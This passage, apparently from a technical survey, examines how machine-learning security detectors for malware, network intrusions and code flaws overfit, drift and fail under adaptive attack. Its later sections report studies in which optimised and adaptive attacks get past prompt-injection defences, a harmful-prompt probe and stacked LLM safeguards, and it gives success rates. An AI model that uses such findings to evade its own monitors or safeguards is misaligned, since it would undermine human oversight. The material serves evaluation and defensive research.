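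The method suits detectors that look for security flaws in source code, because public collections contain both the flawed and repaired versions of many functions (self-contained pieces of a program). In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) found that leading detectors could judge single functions with up to 70% accuracy but could not tell flawed functions from their repaired versions.

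Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, traced much of this failure to function length. They measured how often a detector scores the flawed version of a function above the repaired one, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50%, and all four language models they trained as detectors scored below that. Repairs usually add code, and in the dataset they used, PrimeVul, long functions are more often flawed (9.38% of the longest fifth of the training data, against 0.27% of the shortest). Ranking functions by length alone gave an AUC comparable to that of CodeBERT, one of the four models, so AUC, the usual score, could not show that a model was relying on length.

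To separate the effect of length from that of the repair, they padded flawed functions with comments, which do not affect what a program does. The scores below are made up to show the calculation:

| Version of the function | Length in tokens | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 300 | 0.42 | Passed |
| Flawed, padded with comments | 360 | 0.58 | Flagged |
| Repaired | 360 | 0.53 | Flagged |

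The repaired function scores 0.11 higher than the flawed one because its extra length raises the score by 0.16, while the repair itself lowers it by 0.05. A tester who sees only verdicts would discover that padding sets off an alarm, but would miss the effect of the repair, because the score stays above the threshold when the repair lowers it from 0.58 to 0.53.

CodeBERT produced the same pattern of verdicts on a real function from the SerenityOS operating system. Among repairs that lengthened a function by more than 15%, it scored the flawed version higher in only 25.8% of pairs. Bian and colleagues then built a detector that depends less on length. It scored the flawed version higher in 48.4% of those pairs and in 59.4% of all pairs, which is still not far above guessing. Some of the original detectors also struggled to tell the two versions apart at equal length, so they had learned to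 use length but had learned little about the flaws.

A score may stay the same after a repair simply because the detector never reads the repaired code. CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function. In flawed training functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the repairs lie entirely beyond that point, so CodeBERT receives the same input before and after the repair. Other functions may be impossible to judge without the rest of the program.

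A changed score can mislead too. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of faulty Java programs, points out that real repairs change the surface form of code as well as its meaning. A detector might therefore respond to the style of a repair. Similarly, when code is padded with a long run of empty comments, a detector could be reacting to the unusual comments rather than the length. Testers can guard against this by making the same kind of change in several ways. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) used four kinds of rewriting, such as reversing a comparison, to turn 23,144 functions into 48,182 equivalent ones, and most of the models did worse on them.

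Paired tests cover only the properties that testers think to change, and they are still uncommon. According to *PatchCon* (2026), researchers evaluate most detectors of code flaws only with standard measures such as accuracy and F1.

### Traces of the training data

A membership test estimates whether a particular example was in a detector's training data. In its simplest form, the tester guesses "yes" whenever the detector classifies the example correctly. Suppose a detector is right about 99% of its training examples and 90% of new ones. On an equal mix of the two, the guess is right for 99% of the training examples and 10% of the new ones, or 54.5% overall. In general,

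share of correct guesses = 1/2 + (accuracy in training − accuracy on new examples)/2

The test's accuracy therefore exceeds chance by half the generalisation gap. Using the detector's confidence scores can make the test more sensitive, because a detector may be more confident about examples it has memorised than about others it also classifies correctly.

Membership tests can reveal textbook overfitting but are a poor way to find hidden overfitting. The network detector that learned an address range would be as accurate on new attacks from those addresses as on its training attacks, so a membership test would do no better than chance. A positive result doesn't prove a fault either, since large neural networks can memorise their training data and still predict well.

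Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, adapted membership tests to check whether a group was under-represented in a model's training data. They studied models that predict income, drug doses or a person's gender from a photograph, but not security detectors. The security equivalent would be an antivirus product trained on few PDFs, or a prompt detector trained without one family of jailbreaks.

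The auditor trains her own model on data with the right mix of groups. She then trains a simple classifier to tell, from the accuracy on a batch of queries, whether the answers came from the audited model or from hers. If the audited model had few women in its training data, the classifier should succeed more often with one sex than with the other. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the auditor repeats the procedure on models she has trained with the right mix, and sets a threshold for the difference that only 10% of those models exceed.

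For income prediction, the right mix was half men and half women. The table compares the audit with a simpler check that looks only for a difference in accuracy between the sexes:

| Share of men in the training data | Found by the audit | Found by comparing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 80% | 41% | 0% |
| 70% | 24% | 0% |
| 60% | 15% | 0% |

The simple check failed because the models were often more accurate for women, even when women were rare in the training data. On one collection of photographs, though, the simple check found 99% of the unbalanced models, while the audit found only 64%. The audit is also weak when the imbalance is mild. When men made up 60% of the training data, it found 15% of the unbalanced models, barely more than its false-alarm rate.

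Such an audit would be hard to run on a commercial malware detector. The auditor needs to know the learning method and have data with the right mix, and there is no agreed mix of malware that a training set should contain. A customer who wants to know whether a product misses malicious PDFs can learn more by testing it on malicious PDFs. If the product does miss them, the audit can then help check whether scarce training data could be the reason.

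### Imitating the detector with a decision tree

With the training data, an investigator can build a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the detector and that people can read. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed a widely used method called Trustee. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the data and record its verdicts.
2. Train a decision tree on a random sample to reproduce those verdicts, whether or not they are correct.
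3. Find inputs on which the tree and the detector disagree, add them to the data again so that they count for more, and train a new tree. After about 50 rounds, keep the tree that agrees best with the detector.
4. Prune the tree to the branches that classify the most inputs, for example the top ten.
5. Repeat all this about ten times and keep the tree that agrees most with the others.
6. Have an expert read the remaining branches and test what they suggest.

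Jacobs and colleagues call the tree's agreement with the detector "fidelity". For verdicts, they measure it with F1, treating the detector's verdicts as the correct answers. For numerical scores, they use R², which is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a tree that is no more accurate than always predicting the average score. The fifth step guards against an unlucky sample. In 50 single runs on one detector, some trees agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs.

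Trustee can work without the original training data if the investigator has similar inputs to submit. In *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, Ali and Eshete (2020) trained imitations of two malware detectors from their verdicts alone, and the imitations agreed with the detectors on about 90% of files.

### Shortcuts that Trustee suggested

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published systems whose code and data they could obtain, and then tested the explanations. Three of the cases have F1 scores from before and after:

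| System | Ordinary F1 | Suspected shortcut | Test | F1 in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that recognises VPN traffic | 0.955 | Three bytes near the start | Alter those three bytes | 0.955 |
| | | | Alter the first 128 bytes | 0.398 |
| Random forest, Heartbleed attacks | 1.000 | Connections that stay open | Make new attacks that close the connection | 0.000 |
| nPrintML, several network attacks | 0.999 | Time-to-live | Remove it and other leading features, and retrain | 0.990 |
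| | | | Use the original detector on a university network | 0.282 |

The first system separates encrypted VPN connections from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. A decision tree with three splits, each on one byte, reproduced all of the system's test classifications. Most VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes for reasons unrelated to VPNs.

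But when the researchers altered those three bytes, the network's F1 did not change. Many other bytes also differed because of the missing header, and the network could use those instead. The tree had perfect fidelity on the original data and still gave an incomplete account of what the network relied on. F1 collapsed only after they altered the first 128 bytes. (A change that large may also have destroyed some genuine information.)

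Heartbleed is an attack on a flaw in encryption software that makes a server reveal part of its memory. The tree's first test used the size of the largest packet the server sent. After removing that feature, the researchers found that timing could identify the attacks almost as well, because the recorded attacks had kept their connections open. They then made 1,000 new attacks with the same packet sizes but closed each connection after the server's reply, and the detector recognised none of them. The tree's first test would have caught them, so here too the tree had missed something the detector depended on.

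nPrintML uses 4,480 features, mostly single bits of packet headers. Its tree relied on time-to-live, the counter that Atif and Ali also suspected, because the attacks came from outside the test network and the harmless traffic from inside. Removing one feature after another and retraining hardly lowered the score. On the university network, the original detector caught no denial-of-service attacks and 14.3% of port scans, which are searches for open services. The labels there came partly from another intrusion detector, so the exact figures are uncertain, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.999 to 0.282.

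The tree for Kitsune pointed to packet counts, as Arp and colleagues' simple rule had. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack packets out over time, Kitsune's scores for the attack fell into the range of harmless traffic.

They describe these faults as signs of underspecification, and stress that finding none would not show that a detector is sound. The cases also do not show how common such faults are, because few published systems could be reproduced.

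*Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) used Trustee to examine whether Windows malware detectors had learned to recognise packing, which compresses or encrypts a program and is common in malware but also has legitimate uses. The study trained detectors on six mixes of files in which all the malware was packed and the share of harmless files that were packed rose from zero to 100%. Of the features that Trustee ranked as important, 85% to 90% described packing, file metadata or fragments of text rather than malicious behaviour. An expert sorted the features by hand, so the percentage depends partly on judgement. The study also included no unpacked malware, which would have been the most direct test of whether a detector treats packing as a sign of malware.

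### When the tree misses the attacks

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 connections. A decision tree that never flags anything agrees with the detector on 98% of the connections but explains none of the detector's alarms. When attacks are rare, high overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that a tree explains the detector.

Fu (2026), in *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, a bachelor's thesis, provides a real example. The detector is a neural network that monitors a car's internal network in windows of 64 messages. It flagged 1,096 of 10,000 test windows. Trustee produced a tree with 95 nodes, and pruning reduced it to a single question, which was whether two messages with the same identifier had arrived within 3.41 milliseconds of each other on the same interface. This pruned tree agreed with the detector on 96.1% of the windows, slightly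 more than the full tree's 95.4%. Counting only the windows that the detector flagged gives a different picture:

| Recording | Flagged by the detector | Missed by the pruned tree | Missed by the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (old messages sent again) | 452 | 18 | 18 |
| Denial of service | 238 | 0 | 5 |
| Fuzzing (random message contents) | 192 | 158 | 153 |
| Misuse of diagnostic commands | 141 | 141 | 1 |
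| All others | 73 | 59 | 52 |
| Total | 1,096 | 376 | 229 |

The pruned tree missed every alarm about diagnostic commands. The full tree had a branch for them, but Trustee keeps the branches that classify the most inputs, and this one covered only about 1% of the windows. Pruning therefore removed the rule for a rare attack. That rule also looked the most like a shortcut, since it flagged a window if any message came from one interface, can9.

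Both trees missed most of the fuzzing alarms for another reason. Fu gave them summaries of each window, such as averages and minimums, whereas the detector reads the messages in order. A surrogate can't reproduce a rule that depends on information missing from its inputs.

Investigators can avoid the worst surprises by measuring agreement between the surrogate and the detector separately for flagged inputs and for each attack type. They should also inspect small branches that lead to an alarm. A surrogate is even less suited to finding attacks that the detector misses, because a perfect imitation would miss them too. Testers still need the true labels to find those attacks.

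### Dividing a score among the features

Feature-attribution methods explain one verdict at a time. The best known, SHAP, takes the difference between an input's score and the average score of some reference inputs, and divides it among the input's features. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

Suppose a detector has only two features, packet size and duration, and gives a connection a score of 0.90. SHAP compares this with the scores when one or both features take values from the reference inputs instead:

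| Features at their actual values | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Packet size only | 0.50 |
| Duration only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Packet size adds 0.40 if it is added first and 0.70 if it is added after duration, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Duration adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added second, which averages to 0.25. The two values add up to the whole difference of 0.80. With dozens of features there are too many combinations to try, so SHAP estimates the values. A related method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one input and fits a simple linear model to the detector's scores for them.

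Attribution can help explain underfitting when testers already know which attacks the detector missed. Fu's detector caught only 10.7% of one category of attack, v-mode. In one missed window, SHAP showed no feature that pushed the score substantially towards an alarm. In another, several bytes of the message contents pushed it substantially that way, but the score reached only 0.782, just below the threshold of 0.785. Fu concluded that the detector relies mainly on timing and often misses attacks that change only the message contents.

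SHAP values depend on the reference inputs, and combining features from these with features from the input being explained can produce unrealistic cases, such as a one-packet connection that lasts as long as a long download. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) cautions that SHAP and LIME describe associations within a trained model and do not by themselves establish causal relevance. For example, a SHAP value of 0.55 for packet size does not show whether large packets are a dependable sign of the attack.

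### When explanation tools conflict

*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) compared Trustee and SHAP on the same detectors. For a group of inputs that follow the same path through Trustee's tree, it counted how many of the features on that path were also among SHAP's top features. A score of 1 means all of them were. The researchers averaged this over several paths. They also measured how far the top features stayed the same when they ran Trustee again. These are the results for a recording of Mirai, with fidelity measured by R² before pruning:

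| Detector | Fidelity of the tree | Agreement with SHAP | Trustee's overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.381 | 1.000 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.033 |

For a fourth detector, HELAD, fidelity was 0, and SHAP needed too much memory and time to finish.

HorusEye had the highest agreement between the two tools and the most repeatable explanation, but the tree built to imitate it was less accurate than a constant guess would have been. Two tools can therefore agree, and one can give the same answer every time, without describing the detector correctly.

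Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Kitsune's 115 features are 23 statistics calculated over five time spans. If Trustee selects the packet count over ten seconds and SHAP the count over a minute, the comparison counts this as a disagreement, although both features reflect traffic volume. The tools also measure different things. Trustee identifies features that separate the detector's verdicts across all the data, while SHAP measures what moves the scores within a group.

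Even a single tool can give conflicting results. Jacobs and colleagues obtained a fidelity of 0.99 for Kitsune on the same recording, using equal numbers of harmless and attack packets. Their tree relied on packet counts, whereas the leading features in the 2024 study were mostly correlations between packet sizes. An engineer comparing explanations before and after an update should first check how much they vary when the detector has not changed.

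### Using internal signals

An investigator with full access to a neural network can calculate gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a feature changed slightly. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up these gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each part of the network on the two inputs. For sets of decision trees like the EMBER2024 detector, one version of SHAP works directly from the trees.

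These methods avoid the errors of a poor imitation, but they give different answers. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested several of them on 2,000 intrusion alerts. DeepLIFT did better than SHAP, which did better than integrated gradients, on measures of faithfulness, robustness and reliability. This ranking comes from one neural network and one task.

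Internal signals can also show what information is available to a detector. Fomin's dataset classifier and retention measure showed this for prompts, but neither could prove that the information caused the errors. An investigator can better test the cause by changing an internal signal and measuring the effect, as Fomin did by removing directions from the activations.

### From a suspicion to a confirmed shortcut

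An explanation can suggest a shortcut, but only an intervention on the input or the data can confirm it. In Fu's thesis, SHAP ranked the can9 interface first of 82 features in the 147 windows that the tree had flagged because of it. Fu took this as confirmation of the shortcut, but both tools examined the same detector on the same recordings, in which the interface and the attack nearly always occurred together. Fu leaves removing the feature to future work.

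Changing the recorded interface in otherwise identical windows would show whether this detector's verdicts depend on it. Removing the feature and retraining would test a new detector instead. If the new one still caught the attacks, the recordings would have to contain other signs of them, which could be genuine or further shortcuts. The most informative test would use new recordings, with the same attacks on another interface and harmless diagnostic traffic on can9. If the car allows diagnostic commands only through can9, the interface may be valid evidence, but the detector would still need some way to tell legitimate commands from attacks.

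A detector can still be overfitted even if altering a suspicious feature has no effect. In the VPN case, altering the three suspicious bytes changed nothing because other bytes carried the same information. Testers therefore need to alter related features together and check that the altered inputs could still occur in practice.

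## What changes when attackers adapt to the detector?

Most of the attacks in the tests so far were not designed to evade the specific detector being tested. Real attackers can design theirs to do so, which is one of three reasons threats change.

Some change is ordinary turnover, as companies release new software and criminals start new campaigns regardless of detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used Windows malware collected over nine months of 2024. In each month, 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared in the month before. Attackers also try to evade detectors in general, for example by packing their programs, and a count of new families doesn't distinguish this from turnover. An adaptive attacker responds to one particular detector, altering an attack until that detector no longer flags it.

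The later data in a time-ordered test can reflect turnover and general evasion, but not responses to a new detector, because attackers have had no reason to respond to it yet.

### Why a fixed test set is optimistic

In the earlier example of hidden underfitting, the detector caught 94.6% of all attacks but only 10% of the rare kinds. If attackers discover this weakness and use only the rare kinds, the detection rate falls to 10%, although the detector has not changed.

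If p(a) is the share of method a in the test set and m(a) is the detector's miss rate for it, the test estimates the average miss rate, which is the sum of p(a) × m(a) over all methods. An attacker who can choose freely can use the method with the largest m(a). A more recent and varied test set improves the estimate of the average, but that method may still be rare in it or missing.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports an extreme example. A linear probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 but blocked none of the prompts that an attack had optimised against it.

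*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences against prompt injection, some of them detectors. With one language model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, all from a subset the researchers call vulnerable.

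It is well established that adaptive attacks can defeat defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which they bypassed all eight defences.

### Overfitting to the attacks used in training

Developers can use adversarial training to prepare a detector for attacks altered to evade it. A program alters attacks to find versions that the detector gets wrong, and the developers then train the detector to classify those versions correctly. A detector trained this way can overfit to the examples or to the program that altered them.

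In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied how image classifiers overfit to their training examples. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. No other remedy they tried was reliably better on its own than stopping training early.

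Later researchers found that robust overfitting persists and that accuracy on unaltered images can hide it. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a model trained with a standard method stopped resisting attacks on about 10% of test images late in training, although it still classified the unaltered versions correctly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse when the attacks used in training can make larger changes. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that a newer training algorithm did not remove the problem, and recommends choosing when to stop training by validation performance against several types of attack together.

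That advice also helps with overfitting to the attack program, where the detector learns to resist one way of making attacks but remains vulnerable to others. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes an extreme form, called catastrophic overfitting, to fast attack programs that explore too few directions of change.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, measured overfitting to the program in seven Android malware detectors. They used two attack programs, APG and REPLICANT, which chose from the same set of changes to an app. They trained each detector against one program and then attacked it with both. The table shows the average share of detected malware that got past the detectors after alteration:

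| Program used in training | Success of APG | Success of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

APG kept reusing a small set of changes, so training against it exposed detectors to little variety. After this training, for example, the random forest let through 77.4% of REPLICANT's attacks. A developer who tested it only with APG would have thought it was safe, because it let through only 7.8% of APG's attacks.

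Varied training attacks helped on average, but not for every detector. HCC, trained against REPLICANT, still let through 51.2% of APG's attacks.

A study by He and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in the generated prompt injections used to train a language model, which clustered around two templates. After training, the average success rate of attacks the model had not been trained on still fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the success rate of one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, which the average alone would have hidden.

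### Holding out whole attack methods

If a tester generates 10,000 altered files with one program and sets aside 2,000 of them for testing, the test shows only whether the detector can handle more output from that program. *Phantomware* (2026) criticises the evaluation of an earlier malware detector, EXE-scanner, for this reason.

A better test is to leave one whole attack method out of training, use it against the finished detector, and repeat this for each method. This resembles leave-one-dataset-out testing, but with attack methods in place of data sources. Methods differ in strength, so testers also need to know how well each one works against a detector without adversarial training and against one trained on that method.

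Li and colleagues report all of these figures for a Windows malware detector that converts each file into an image. One attack changed the image's pixel values directly, whether or not a working program could produce them. The other changed the file itself and kept the malware working.

| Adversarial training | Success of attacks on the image | Success of attacks on the file | Unaltered malware caught |
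|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Attacks on the image | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Attacks on the file | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Training against either method greatly reduced that method's success but gave no measurable protection against the other, since the difference between 12.9% and 13.8% is far smaller than the variation between months. The researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught before it was altered, so these rates describe the malware that was easiest to detect.

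Testers should also hold out some of the attacker's possible changes from training, because two attack programs that use the same changes are not fully separate methods. McFadden and colleagues repeated their training against REPLICANT with only half of the available changes. REPLICANT's attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the changes.

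The size of the changes also matters. The detector that missed 3.2% of attacks on the image missed 75.9% when the same method could make changes four times as large. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), adversarial training helped when attackers could alter only about five bytes of a file, but attacks still got through when attackers could alter more.

### Does an older detector become easier to attack?

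*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines the effects of deliberate attacks and the passage of time together. It covers Android apps from 2008 to 2020, which other researchers had run on real phones and on emulators (programs that imitate a phone). Its static features are the permissions and actions an app declares, and its dynamic features are counts of the requests a running app makes to the operating system.

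The study trained seven types of detector on apps from one year and tested them on apps from other years, with and without small changes to the features. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both fell as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between this gap and the loss of accuracy under attack was 0.69 to 0.76 for static features and 0.56 to 0.68 for dynamic ones. With static features, accuracy under attack often fell faster than ordinary accuracy, especially for detectors trained on the earliest years.

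The study then retrained the detectors on all past years. In the table, the last column is the loss of accuracy under attack compared with a test on apps from the training year:

| Features | Apps run on | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 10.5 |
| | | All past years | 82.7% | 56.3% | 3.6 |
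| Static | Real phones | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| | | All past years | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Dynamic | Emulator | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 18.0 |
| | | All past years | 60.5% | 57.2% | 22.7 |
| Dynamic | Real phones | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| | | All past years | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |

For static features, retraining recovered about two-thirds of the loss on the emulator and 85% on real phones. For dynamic features, the loss grew after retraining, contrary to the unqualified claim in the study's abstract that retraining reduces it. On the emulator, accuracy under attack fell from 72.8% to 57.2%. The last column understates this damage because each loss is relative to that set-up's own starting score.

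The attacks caused little of the accuracy loss with dynamic features. Accuracy was nearly as low without the attacks as with them, and retraining lowered both. The attacks could change each count by at most one, so they rarely changed a classification. With static features, the attacks lowered accuracy by about 26 to 31 points.

The study made these changes to lists of features and did not check that a working app could have them. It also tried a second attack method, which never succeeded. In three of the four set-ups, the rules that kept the feature values valid removed most or all of that method's changes, so its failure is weak evidence about the detectors. Testers who see a very low success rate should first check that the attack still changed some feature values.

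Retraining can also weaken protection that a detector already had. McFadden and colleagues updated their adversarially trained detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps. Over three years, attacks succeeded 19.4% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% without the updates. When the updates also included altered malware, the rate fell to 0.6%, and the detectors performed about as well on ordinary apps. But the attack program had learned its strategy at the start and did not adapt to the updated detectors, so an attacker who did adapt would probably succeed more often.

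### How much can real attackers do?

Defenders can object that such tests give attackers too much freedom, because real malware must still work after the attacker changes it. Of the 2,381 features in one Windows dataset, Yang and colleagues considered only 17 safe to change. In Li and colleagues' experiment, attacks on the image always beat the original detector, but attacks that kept the malware working succeeded only 12.9% of the time.

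That low rate for working malware is specific to this detector, however. The same method succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes.

Attackers can target drift monitors too. But Yang and colleagues found that a large change that fools the malware detector can also make a file unusual enough for CADE, a drift monitor, to send it to an analyst.

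Defenders can also limit how many times an attacker can try, unless the attacker has a copy of the detector. McFadden and colleagues let REPLICANT practise on one detector and then attack another, seeing only the verdicts. With up to 20 submissions per app, it got 78.8% of the malware through. Samples prepared on the practice detector and submitted unchanged succeeded 43.3% of the time. A limit on submissions therefore helps, but it has to be strict, because on average REPLICANT did better than the unchanged samples within three submissions. The benefit was largest for DRMD when the practice detector differed from it in type, features and training period. REPLICANT then succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for unchanged samples.

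A third reply is that no single detector has to stop everything if several work together. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, the pair misses 4% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 12% when ρ = 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same attacks. The benefit of adding a second detector can therefore be much smaller than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

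Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards on two older language models. On the main model, most of the protection came from a classifier that checks prompts and answers, which cut the success rate of one attack method from 74% to 3%. A different method got past the classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Five of the other six safeguards had no clear effect on the first method when used alone.

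The formula also assumes that every detector receives the same input, but one safeguard in a stack may change a prompt before it reaches the next. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, more attacks got past the whole stack than predicted from measurements of each safeguard separately. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

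## When a detector fails on new threats, what was the cause, and does retraining cure it?

Suppose a detector has an error of 2% on its old test set and 25% on this year's inputs. Any of four causes could be behind the rise:

- The detector relied on patterns in the old data that did not last, such as an address range. This is overfitting.
- The model or its features can't express the difference between the new attacks and harmless inputs. For example, the features may describe only a program's file, while the new malware stands out only when it runs. This is underfitting.
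- The old data contained nothing like the new attacks.
- The relation between features and label changed, which is concept shift in the strict sense.

The right remedy depends on why the detector failed. Retraining on new examples helps if the old data lacked the attack, but not if the features can't capture the difference between the attack and benign activity. Retraining would also raise an overfitted detector's score, although the new version might rely on accidental patterns in the new data.

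### A sequence of refits

Developers with labels for some of the new inputs can narrow down the cause by training the same kind of model on different data.

Developers start by training the detector on new data alone and testing it on other new data, preferably from later dates so that the test contains fewer near-copies of the training examples. If the error is still 22%, unsuitable old training data can't fully explain it. The most likely causes are then the model, the features or the labels, though too few new examples could also be responsible. To check this, developers can train on an equally small sample of old data and see whether the error on the old test stays near 2%.

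If the model's error on new data is only 3%, the next step is to train it on old and new data together and test it on both. Errors of 2% on the old data and 3% on the new would mean that one rule can work for both periods. No single rule can do so if the relation between features and labels has changed. Suppose 22% of the inputs in each period have features that also appear in the other period, but with the opposite label. A rule that classifies such an input correctly in one period will misclassify it in the other, so these inputs add at least 22 percentage points to the sum of the two errors. If the model split these extra errors evenly between the periods, its error rates would be about 13% and 14%.

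A model trained on both periods together can also perform poorly because it is too simple to learn both, so developers should repeat the test with a larger model. Good performance on both periods doesn't prove that the relation between features and labels stayed the same. If some features reveal a file's age, the model can learn one rule for old files and another for new ones.

Developers can also test whether the old data alone could have produced a better detector. They train other models on it, varying the algorithm, the features and the random seed, then keep those that match the original's 2% error on the old test and try them on the new data. If one has an error of 5% there, the old data held enough information to avoid the failure. With many candidates, one may do well by luck, so it needs a second test on new data that wasn't used to choose it. If every candidate fails, a better detector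 may still have been possible with the old data.

| Likely cause | Trained on new data: error on new | Trained on both: error on old / new | Best alternative trained on old data: error on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable patterns | 3% | 2% / 3% | 5% |
| Nothing similar in the old data | 3% | 2% / 3% | 24% |
| Changed relation | 3% | 13% / 14% | 24% |
| Inadequate model, features or labels | 22% | – | – |

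Developers can't always foresee an avoidable failure. If the training procedure is underspecified, as it may have been for the five Android networks that differed only in their random seeds, the old test can't separate the good models from the bad.

### Two families behind most of a decline

A detector can fail for different reasons on different attack families at the same time. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) ran part of this sequence on the five largest families in the Transcendent dataset. They trained a simple linear detector with Drebin's features on the first six months of apps. For each later month, they also trained one version that received half of that month's apps and another that received only the malware from that half. They tested all three detectors on the other half.

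Adding the month's harmless apps made little difference, so changes in harmless apps explained little of the decline. Most of the decline came from two malware families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua did not occur in the first six months, so the original training data had no examples of it. Adding Dnotua apps from six later months to that data raised F1 substantially.

To see whether families had changed internally, they trained a separate detector on six months of each family, together with harmless apps, and tested it on later months:

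| Family | Later apps caught by its own detector |
|---|---|
| Revmob | 100% |
| Dnotua | 98.7% |
| Dowgin | 84.0% |
| Airpush | 51.4% |
| Kuguo | 36.8% |

Airpush and Kuguo had apparently changed. Yet the detector trained on Dowgin caught 93.7% of the later Kuguo apps, while flagging slightly fewer harmless apps than Kuguo's own detector did. The old data therefore did contain information that would have helped against later Kuguo apps, but in another family's files. (The family names come from antivirus products, which may also have confused the two.)

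The refits also show that retraining can restore a detector's score without removing the underlying fault. One of the features that gained the most weight for catching Dnotua was googletagmanager.com, the address of a legitimate tracking service. It appears in 88.6% of Dnotua apps but also in 39.2% of harmless ones. The updated detector would be vulnerable if Dnotua's authors stopped using the service.

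Chow and colleagues tested the monthly versions on apps from the same month as their extra training data, so some of the improvement may come from test apps that were near-copies of training apps. Testing on the following month would have been stricter.

### Dividing the loss between inputs and labels

Statisticians can also split a rise in error by calculation. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a standard formula. If r₀(x) is the detector's old error rate on inputs like x, and r₁(x) is its new one, then

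rise in error = (average of r₀ over new inputs − average of r₀ over old inputs) + average of (r₁ − r₀) over new inputs

The part in the first brackets measures the effect of a different mix of inputs. The rest measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and labels. Here is an example with two kinds of file:

| | Share, old | Error, old | Share, new | Error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
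| Ordinary files | 90% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| Compressed files | 10% | 11% | 50% | 49% |
| All files | | 2% | | 25% |

With the new mix and the old error rates, the error would be 6%, so the mix accounts for 4 of the 23 points. The other 19 reflect a changed relation between features and labels only if compressed files otherwise look the same as before. If the compressed files now include a new malware family with different features, dividing the files more finely would attribute much of the loss to the change in inputs.

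When a new family appears, there may be no old error rate for similar inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the relation only on inputs common to both periods. It separately reports the losses from moving between those shared inputs and each period's full mix. A large loss on inputs found only in the new period suggests that developers need more data.

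If the relation has changed, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) offers a method, SGShift, for finding a small set of features that explains the change. Its accuracy claim is based on tests with partly artificial data, where the researchers knew which features had shifted.

### New features or new values?

Malware also introduces features that did not exist when developers built the detector, such as the name of a new encryption library. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call this feature-space drift in *Is It Overkill?*. In data-space drift, the features stay the same but their values or combinations change, as when ransomware starts writing to the disk ten times as often.

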